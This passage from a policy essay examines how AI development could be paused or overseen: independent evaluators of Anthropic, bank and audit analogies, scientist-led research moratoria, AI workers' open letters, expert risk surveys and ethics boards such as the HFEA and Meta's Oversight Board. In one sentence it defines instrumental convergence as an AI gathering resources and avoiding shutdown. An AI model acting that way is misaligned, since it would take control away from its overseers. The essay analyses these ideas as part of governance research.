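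Bank regulation supports the critics' point about legal power. American bank examiners can demand a bank's records, and misleading them is a crime. The bank cannot make them leave, and their agencies can remove its managers or order it to stop a practice. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its management and controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. Evaluators at AI companies have no power to impose a similar restriction.

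But supervisors do not always use their powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

Enron's history fits only part of Karpf's argument. The company hid its debts with misleading accounts that its auditor, Andersen, had approved, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's auditors worked in Enron's offices, and some later took jobs with the company. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account.

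All this supports Karpf's warning about money and revolving doors. He blames such failures on a lack of government enforcement, but American law already required Enron to have an independent audit. Enron could still choose, pay and replace its auditor. A law that only required every AI company to hire an evaluator would have the same weakness. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect auditors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made those companies' independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The accord's board committee resembles the last of these reforms, but the accord has no equivalent of the other two.

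METR is less exposed than Andersen was in one important way, because it would lose no fees if Anthropic ended the arrangement, but it would lose access it needs for its work. Accenture looks more like Andersen because it partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still gains from good relations with the company.

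Anthropic's main defence is that publishing everything about its safety work would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can see the secret evidence and tell the public what follows from it. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but can require METR to remove confidential details. METR may then disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed details.

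METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this even though it was awkward for its host, which is a good sign for its independence. But METR has little power, because Anthropic remained free to decide what, if anything, to do about the finding.

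Amodei has asked governments to make the system mandatory by requiring evaluators at every frontier company, which is one of his five principles for legislation. According to the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed rules would exclude evaluators with financial ties to a developer and would assign evaluators to companies, so that no company could pick the most lenient. That would address much of what went wrong at Enron. Until such a law exists, a contract could provide some of the same protection. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could have given an auditor enforceable powers in a legal agreement. Such an agreement might, for example, guarantee access for several years, so that the company could not end it after an unwelcome report.

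### How to tell whether a delay is real

Anthropic's announcement left some readers unsure what had changed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's record mixed because it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

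The most direct evidence would be a schedule from before the decision showing that pretraining was due to start in November, along with records of what the chips ran instead. If they ran reinforcement learning for other models during those six weeks, capabilities kept growing by another route. METR's team could ask to see both the schedule and the records, and confirm the answer in a few sentences without publishing anything useful to a competitor. OpenAI's evaluators could do the same for the September halt by stating when it began and ended and which training runs it covered.

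The transfer of 100 employees may be better evidence of caution than the delay. A company that only wanted to look cautious would have little reason to take skilled people away from the teams that improve its models. The transfer would be weaker evidence if the employees returned to their old jobs in January.

It would also help to know what Anthropic has to achieve before it resumes. Amodei has named two goals, better security and better alignment, but he gives no measure of either in the passage announcing the delay. If the company published a standard it could fail, outsiders could check whether it restarted because it had met the standard or because six weeks had passed. Measurements of progress will not settle the question, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is too imprecise to show the effect of a six-week delay.

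January will be a harder test. If the security work is unfinished and OpenAI is training a larger model, extending the delay will hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did, and the delay will be too long to explain as an ordinary gap between training runs.

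## Should scientists decide?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, managers decide whether to stop a training run. Scientists could instead decide as a profession which work to postpone, regardless of who employs them. Biologists have done this several times since 1974, and AI researchers began calling for pauses in 2023.

### Who should choose what scientists study

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for scientific self-government in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares research to a group assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They finish soonest if each person watches which pieces the others place and then looks for the next one that fits. A supervisor would only slow them down, because no single person can foresee the steps. Scientists coordinate similarly, by reading one another's published results. Each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping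 judgements keep standards similar across science even though nobody understands the whole.

Polanyi concludes that governments can stop research but cannot steer it, since nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell took a question on BBC radio about practical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. The story supports his point about planning, but it also shows that distinguished scientists can fail to foresee a weapon that others are already building.

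His argument depends on scientists choosing their own problems and publishing what they find. At frontier AI companies, executives set the priorities and keep many results secret, so researchers at different companies cannot correct one another as he describes.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher accepts that scientists know best how to answer research questions, but does not think they alone should choose the questions. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that the importance of a line of research depends on what people want to know or do, and that scientists have no special authority about that. He calls science "well-ordered" if its priorities match those that an ideal discussion would produce. In that discussion, representatives with different outlooks learn from scientists what research might achieve and from one another what others need, and they revise their wishes accordingly.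 Experts then estimate each project's chance of success. Finally, the representatives divide the budget and rule out methods they consider immoral, and scientists carry out the research.

Kitcher proposes judging real institutions by what informed citizens would conclude in an ideal discussion, though he does not expect any country to hold that discussion in full. He does not want a simple vote, because uninformed voters might abandon valuable research. His standard is hard to apply, since nobody knows exactly what an imaginary discussion would conclude. For AI, it suggests that researchers should estimate how dangerous a training run is and how much a delay would help, while informed citizens decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

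### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

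In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter calling for a moratorium, or agreed halt, on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

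About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and argued for three days. On the last evening, lawyers pointed out that a scientist whose laboratory caused an outbreak could be sued. The next morning, almost everyone backed a compromise that let most experiments resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk.

The conference proposed four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. At the lowest level, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks at reduced air pressure, shower before leaving, and treat the air and waste. For riskier experiments, they would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The conference said researchers should not attempt a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs,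 with the precautions then available.

In June 1976 the NIH turned these proposals into guidelines, with four levels of physical containment, three grades of weakened bacteria and a list of banned experiments. An institution that broke the rules could lose its grants. The moratorium had lasted about seven months, but some experiments had to wait longer because nobody had yet bred the weakened bacteria they required.

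Almost everyone at Asilomar was a scientist. Environmental groups, laboratory technicians and people who lived near laboratories had no representatives there. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Berg later defended this choice, arguing that a narrow discussion of laboratory safety could reach agreement in a few days. But scientists had the least claim to decide for everyone on the subjects that were excluded. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work but objected that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a panel of residents review the research.

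The pause held mostly because of practical circumstances rather than the scientists' virtue. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the people who signed the letter ran several of them. Most depended on public grants, so they expected the NIH to enforce whatever rules came next. Hardly anyone stood to lose money, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in April 1976, more than a year after the moratorium ended.

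Scientists followed the NIH guidelines less reliably when more was at stake. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin, and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The guidelines did not legally bind private companies.

Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. But scientists could not have known in 1974 that no epidemic would follow, and learning more was worth a seven-month delay.

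### Flu viruses and mirror life

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Bird flu rarely spreads between people but kills many of those it infects. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which they later extended. Both groups published their original results during the pause, so it delayed only further work.

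The US government imposed the next pause in 2014. After federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, flu and smallpox samples, it stopped funding experiments likely to make certain viruses more dangerous. Researchers could not end this pause themselves, and it lasted three times as long as their own. The government lifted it when it adopted a new system for reviewing such experiments.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody try to make one and that funders refuse to pay for such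 work. Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

| Pause | Who imposed it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide | About seven months, followed by strict rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Scientists | Experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | One year |
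| Flu, SARS and MERS, 2014 | US government | Federal money for 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions | Three years and two months |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists | Early work towards mirror cells | No end date |

The scientists who warned about mirror life called for the longest halt, but it also meant giving up the least. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and no company depended on making one. They could also exempt the most useful related research, such as work on mirror-image molecules for medicines. Scientists seem most able to stop work that is still distant and unprofitable, whereas companies already build and sell frontier AI.

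### What AI researchers have asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it.

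No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI the same year. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not ask anyone to stop work. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter could postpone their own experiments, but most people who signed the 2023 pause letter were not training AI models themselves.

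The institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Scientists and the public would therefore each have a veto, which is closer to Kitcher's view than to Polanyi's. The ban also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. But the statement does not specify who counts as a scientist, how much agreement makes a consensus or who would measure it.

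*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from people inside the AI companies, warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

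*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement opened on July 28 with 1,134 names. The count reached 1,273 on July 30, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rough count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed on the first day. The shares among researchers are probably higher, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and included people in sales and other jobs.

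The signatories wanted governments to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This limited request made the statement easy to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the statement didn't specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown, a question that scientists at Asilomar tried to answer for DNA research by setting containment levels.

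Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, called the statement too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse, the bridge would be closed immediately. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a stronger statement. Some signatories do not think scientists should set the pace. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should decide it, and that the public first needs much more information about what companies are training and using internally.

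### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and said he was leaving the industry. In a post on X that reached more than 100 million people, he wrote that neither OpenAI, his previous employer, nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI.

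Coxon gave up money to say this, leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, although he still held shares in OpenAI. This is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. Fortune (2026) complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected a company under pressure to cut corners eventually. His resignation is therefore a warning about incentives he had worked under, and provides little evidence of misconduct.

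After a researcher resigned from Anthropic, two colleagues who stayed supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

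The resignation also had political effects. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei called for a slower pace the same month, but he had signed the July statement too, so there is no way to know how much Coxon influenced him.

A single researcher cannot stop a training run by resigning, but researchers acting together might be able to. OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave and got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO. Researchers have not publicly used that power to stop a training run, and it may shrink because AI agents, which cannot resign in protest, already do much of the companies' research work.

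### Can researchers judge their own employers?

Most frontier researchers work for the companies that a delay would slow, and own shares that it could make less valuable. In 1974, a delay could put a biologist behind a rival but seldom threatened their savings. Anthropic seems to recognise this conflict of interest. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), job candidates say Anthropic's interviewers ask how they would feel if the company's stock fell to zero.

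Marks reports that senior staff, who usually own the most shares, are the most worried, so pay does not determine what people think. But it may affect which remedies they support. The July statement calls for a way to slow every company at once, which would protect each company's position better than slowing down alone. People who find the risk intolerable also tend to leave or never join, so those who remain are more likely to think that building the technology is justified.

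Employees may also be unable to say what they know. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but their employers, as The Hill reported. A copy of the July 2026 list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 267 anonymous entries among the first 1,134, so almost a quarter of these people preferred not to give their names, even for a statement that their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed.

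Academic researchers have more independence, but they know less about unreleased models. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should advance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

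Estimates of the risk depend on how the question is worded. In the previous round of the survey, in 2022, which drew 738 responses, the median estimate was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specifically mentioned people losing control of advanced AI. Such estimates are a better guide to how worried researchers are than to the true probability.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (2025) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 70% opposed halting research on AGI until there was a way to control it fully, but 77% thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue AGI directly. If these respondents had set the pace, they would probably have rejected a moratorium and supported stricter safety requirements.

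Publishing papers on AI does not make someone an expert on its dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out. The sample is also small.

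All these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed many minds. The July statement can't show how many, because its signers were self-selected and made up only about 4% of staff at the three companies with the most signatures. A new survey could ask a random sample of researchers, inside and outside the companies, what test result should stop a training run. If they agreed, that would be more useful than another average of how worried they are.

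Researchers are also more optimistic about AI than most people. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults in the United States, 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts may understand the benefits better. They may also be more likely to receive them, or may have chosen their careers because they were already optimistic.

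Even perfect estimates of the risk would not settle whether to delay AI, because the decision also depends on how much future generations count. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 5%, another puts it at 0.5%, and both think a year's delay would remove a tenth of it. The delay would then lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points on the first estimate and 0.05 on the second. In the earlier calculation, in which AI halves deaths and only people alive today count, a year's delay was worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.09 points, so only the first expert would wait. But if the loss of future generations makes extinction ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.009 points and the second expert should wait too, even though neither estimate has changed.

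## What have ethics committees been able to stop?

Governments, universities and companies often refer ethical questions, such as how much weight to give future generations, to an ethics committee. Scientists usually sit on these committees with lawyers, philosophers or members of the public, so that no profession decides alone. Some committees can only advise. Others can refuse a project, and an institution that lets it go ahead anyway risks losing its funding. A few operate under laws that make it a crime to defy them.

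### Refusing research on people

In 1972 the Associated Press revealed that US government doctors had observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, for 40 years without treating them, even after penicillin became available. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution that wanted federal health money for research on people to have an institutional review board (IRB) examine its studies. A board can demand changes to a study, reject it or suspend it after it has started, and the institution's leaders cannot overrule a rejection.

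Most AI development falls outside this system because the boards exist to protect people who take part in studies. Training a model is usually not research about a person, so many boards decline to review it (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). Federal rules also tell boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board could protect volunteers testing a chatbot without being able to consider the chatbot's later effects on society.

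The rules also rarely cover companies that spend their own money. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether other people's moods affected theirs. Two of the three authors had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

### Stanford's review of AI research

In 2020 a group at Stanford University began to fill part of this gap with its Ethics and Society Review, which considers risks to society. The review has power because a Stanford institute that funds AI research agreed not to release a grant until the applicants had completed it.

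Applicants describe the main risks of their project and explain how its design will reduce them. Early on, some applicants named a risk but argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a specific remedy. At least two panel members read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. Its members came from nine departments, including computer science, philosophy, medicine and history, but all were Stanford faculty.

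One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect the rest. It also asked whether schools would use the system to replace teachers. The team promised to test the tutor on diverse groups of students and to design it for use with a teacher in the room. The panel then approved the project.

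In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. The panel could not have refused funding by itself because the institute made the final decision.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the small projects' lead researchers, and about two-thirds of the projects responded. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. In 26 of the 35 projects, panel members had raised risks that the applicants had missed. But only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made, and some had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The results suggest that the review takes little effort and helps researchers notice problems, but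 they provide little evidence about whether the panel could stop a project that its researchers badly wanted to pursue.

Stanford's method could work inside a company too. Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying review to other resources, such as permission to hire. At a frontier AI company, the most powerful resource to tie to review would probably be computing time, so that no large training run could begin until a committee had reviewed it.

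### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain gave an ethics committee's advice the force of criminal law. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique also gave scientists living human embryos to study, and no country had a law on the subject. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what to allow. A minister told Parliament that its members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian (Hansard, 1984).

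The committee began with little sign of public support. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) describes a count, found in the committee's files, of letters sent to the committee and the government. Of these, 284 were against experiments on embryos and only eight were in favour of IVF. People who write such letters are not a fair sample of the public, but members knew they would have to persuade a sceptical Parliament.

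They set aside the question of when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science, and asked how much protection an embryo should have. A briefing paper listed possible limits of 5 to 6 days, 11 to 12 days and 14 days. It warned that a limit based on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive might lose its justification with the next technical advance.

Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, helped it find a reason that did not depend on technology. At about 14 days a line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo, and the layers that will become its organs and tissues start to form. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that the embryo can no longer split into twins after this point, which makes it easier to regard as one individual.

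Seven of the Warnock committee's 16 members dissented. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos for research. The majority's report, published in 1984, recommended allowing licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old, under a new regulator. Parliament took six years to agree. In 1985 members of Parliament (MPs) voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme that followed Warnock's proposals, while scientists and patients campaigned for the research. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it.

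The resulting law, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects public and private clinics and research centres. A government minister appoints all of its members. Doctors, embryo researchers and people who fund such research must make up at least a third of the ordinary members but fewer than half, and none of them can be chair or deputy chair.

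### Why the limit lasted

In an essay for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, Warnock argued that a limit set in days was easier to enforce than one based on an embryo's stage of development. Under a stage-based limit, an accused scientist could have claimed that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed expert investigation. But "everyone can count up to 14", and inspectors can check the dates in a laboratory's records. She conceded that a slightly different number would have worked as well. BioEdge quotes her as saying that the fixed number was the only reason the law "managed to get through Parliament".

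The committee's membership mattered too. Warnock thought Parliament would never have permitted IVF and stem cell research if the ideas had come from scientists alone, because many people suspected scientists of pursuing knowledge regardless of the consequences. McLaren could explain the biology, but the recommendation was more persuasive because most of the committee's members did not do such research. The scientists at Asilomar were easier to accuse of serving themselves because they wrote their own rules for recombinant DNA.

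However, a good committee was not enough to get a limit into law. An American ethics board had also proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, but it never became law, according to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. The British limit had a regulator and criminal penalties behind it. Franklin also describes a bargain in which scientists accepted close supervision in exchange for permission to continue.

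A less flattering explanation is that the limit barely restricted scientists. Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that it may have been only a symbol of what the public would accept. When the law passed, nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. The record was nine days until 2016, when researchers kept one alive for 13 days and destroyed it to comply with the law. The rule's first 26 years are therefore evidence that a committee could win agreement to a limit, but not that the limit could hold back scientists who wanted to go further.

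The years since 2016 are a better test of the 14-day limit, and it has held. Scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not because their methods fail, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* points out. Pressure to change the limit has grown, though only Parliament can change it. In 2024 the HFEA recommended 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent advisory body, proposed 30 days. Each project that went beyond 14 days would have to justify its own limit, which would become an enforceable condition of its licence. Inspectors could still count the days, but the regulator would have to judge each project's case for going past 14 days.

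Warnock believed that scientists could learn a surprising amount from even two or three more days, but she wanted to keep the rule for now. Opponents had always predicted that scientists would ask for more time as soon as they could use it, and she feared that a new debate could undo the progress made since 1990.

AI does not yet have an equivalent of the 14-day limit. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is easy to measure, but nobody has identified a value at which a model becomes dangerous. A committee could choose a figure somewhat arbitrarily, as Warnock's partly did, and set it beyond what companies can currently reach, so they would have little to lose by agreeing. But it might have much less time than Warnock's did. The Act came eight years after her committee was appointed, and embryo research did not reach the limit for another 26.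 ChatGPT is only four years old, and a limit that looked distant today could start to affect companies within months.

### Boards that companies set up

Companies can create an ethics board much faster than a parliament can, and close it just as quickly. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an external council to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. Time reported that one of its eight members declined the invitation within a week and that Google staff petitioned against another, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The appointment of a drone company executive also revived worries about military uses of AI, according to the Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019).

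Google ended the council on April 4, after nine days and before its first meeting. In a note added to its announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), the company said the council "can't function as we wanted". Google had chosen the members, and no rule prevented it from dissolving the council when the choice went wrong.

In 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a report by former board members. A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools, a use the board had never considered.

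The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive not to announce the plan without consulting the board. Nine of the 12 members resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had influenced some of the company's earlier decisions. Axon halted the project at about the same time, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations achieved what the board's vote had not, but the members could resign only once. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, and the former members' report describes Axon as still pursuing armed drones.

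OpenAI introduced an advisory council on users' mental health in October 2025. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council that will "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy use. Hours after the introduction, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The council unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. One worry was that OpenAI's system for estimating age mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so this error could give about 12 million of them access to the erotic conversations.

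In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but said it still intended to release it. The company gave several reasons, including other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, so it is unclear how much the council's opposition mattered. The council, which OpenAI was still consulting in February 2026, advises on well-being and has no say over when training runs begin. OpenAI also wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", which means the council's advice does not bind it.

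Meta has given an outside body more power, but only over Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, but cannot delay an AI model. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) found that the board was then the only one at an AI company whose decisions were binding. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations on general policy but does not have to follow them. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing these changes hastily, but could not reverse them.

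The table compares these company boards with bodies that have legal power.

| | Review board (IRB) | HFEA | Axon's former board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At least five, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution | 14, appointed by a minister | 12 outside experts | 22 in 2023, paid for part-time work |
| Funding | The institution, or fees for each review | About 95% from fees on the fertility sector | Axon paid members $5,000 a year and $5,000 per meeting | A trust that Meta funds several years in advance |
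| Information | The research plan, before work starts | Inspections, incident reports and a register of treatments | Mostly what Axon chose to share | The disputed post and Meta's answers to questions |
| Publication | No duty to inform the public | Minutes, and an annual report to Parliament | Two annual reports | Its decisions, with reasons |
| If it is ignored | The institution can lose federal research money | Prosecution or loss of a licence | Resignations and bad publicity | Meta breaks its agreement, if the case concerns a single post |

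Industry funding has not made the HFEA powerless. According to an HFEA newsletter, it charges clinics a fee for each IVF treatment, and they cannot avoid paying by choosing a more lenient regulator. Some American researchers can choose their review board, so those who want quick approval can look for a lenient one. In 2009, congressional investigators sent a fake study of a surgical gel to three commercial boards that charge for reviews. Two refused to approve it, but the third did.

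### How to give a company's board more power

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They do not recommend one design for every company, but their analysis suggests what a board would need to slow dangerous work.

An ethics board could advise directors, assess risks, review releases or receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues call the decision to deploy a model "a decisive moment", but to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack, a board would also have to review training and internal use. Whistleblowers could bring it warnings like those OpenAI's executives did not heed.

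A board inside the company learns more from colleagues, but management can disband it. An outside board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, although the company can still break the contract and pay the penalty. In the earlier example, a firm earned an extra $1 billion by releasing a dangerous model early. A $100 million penalty would not deter that firm, and a company has little reason to agree to a penalty of more than $1 billion.

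The choice of members can destroy a board, as Google discovered. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members, that the board then choose their successors, and that nobody be allowed to remove members for their decisions. Members also need enough time. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, which would be far too few at a company that releases a model every few months.

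Voting rules also affect speed. A board that needs a large majority to act may deadlock. A deadlock delays a model that needs the board's approval, but lets through one that can go ahead unless the board objects, just as American drug companies could once sell a product if the regulator stayed silent.

Even a well-designed board could do harm if employees became less careful because they expected it to catch their mistakes. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat a board as an extra layer of protection, and they doubt that many companies would create a powerful one. Meta's example supports this. The company gave away decisions about individual posts, which bring it criticism whatever it does and rarely affect its income, whereas delaying a frontier model could cost billions.

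### Ethics washing and needless delay

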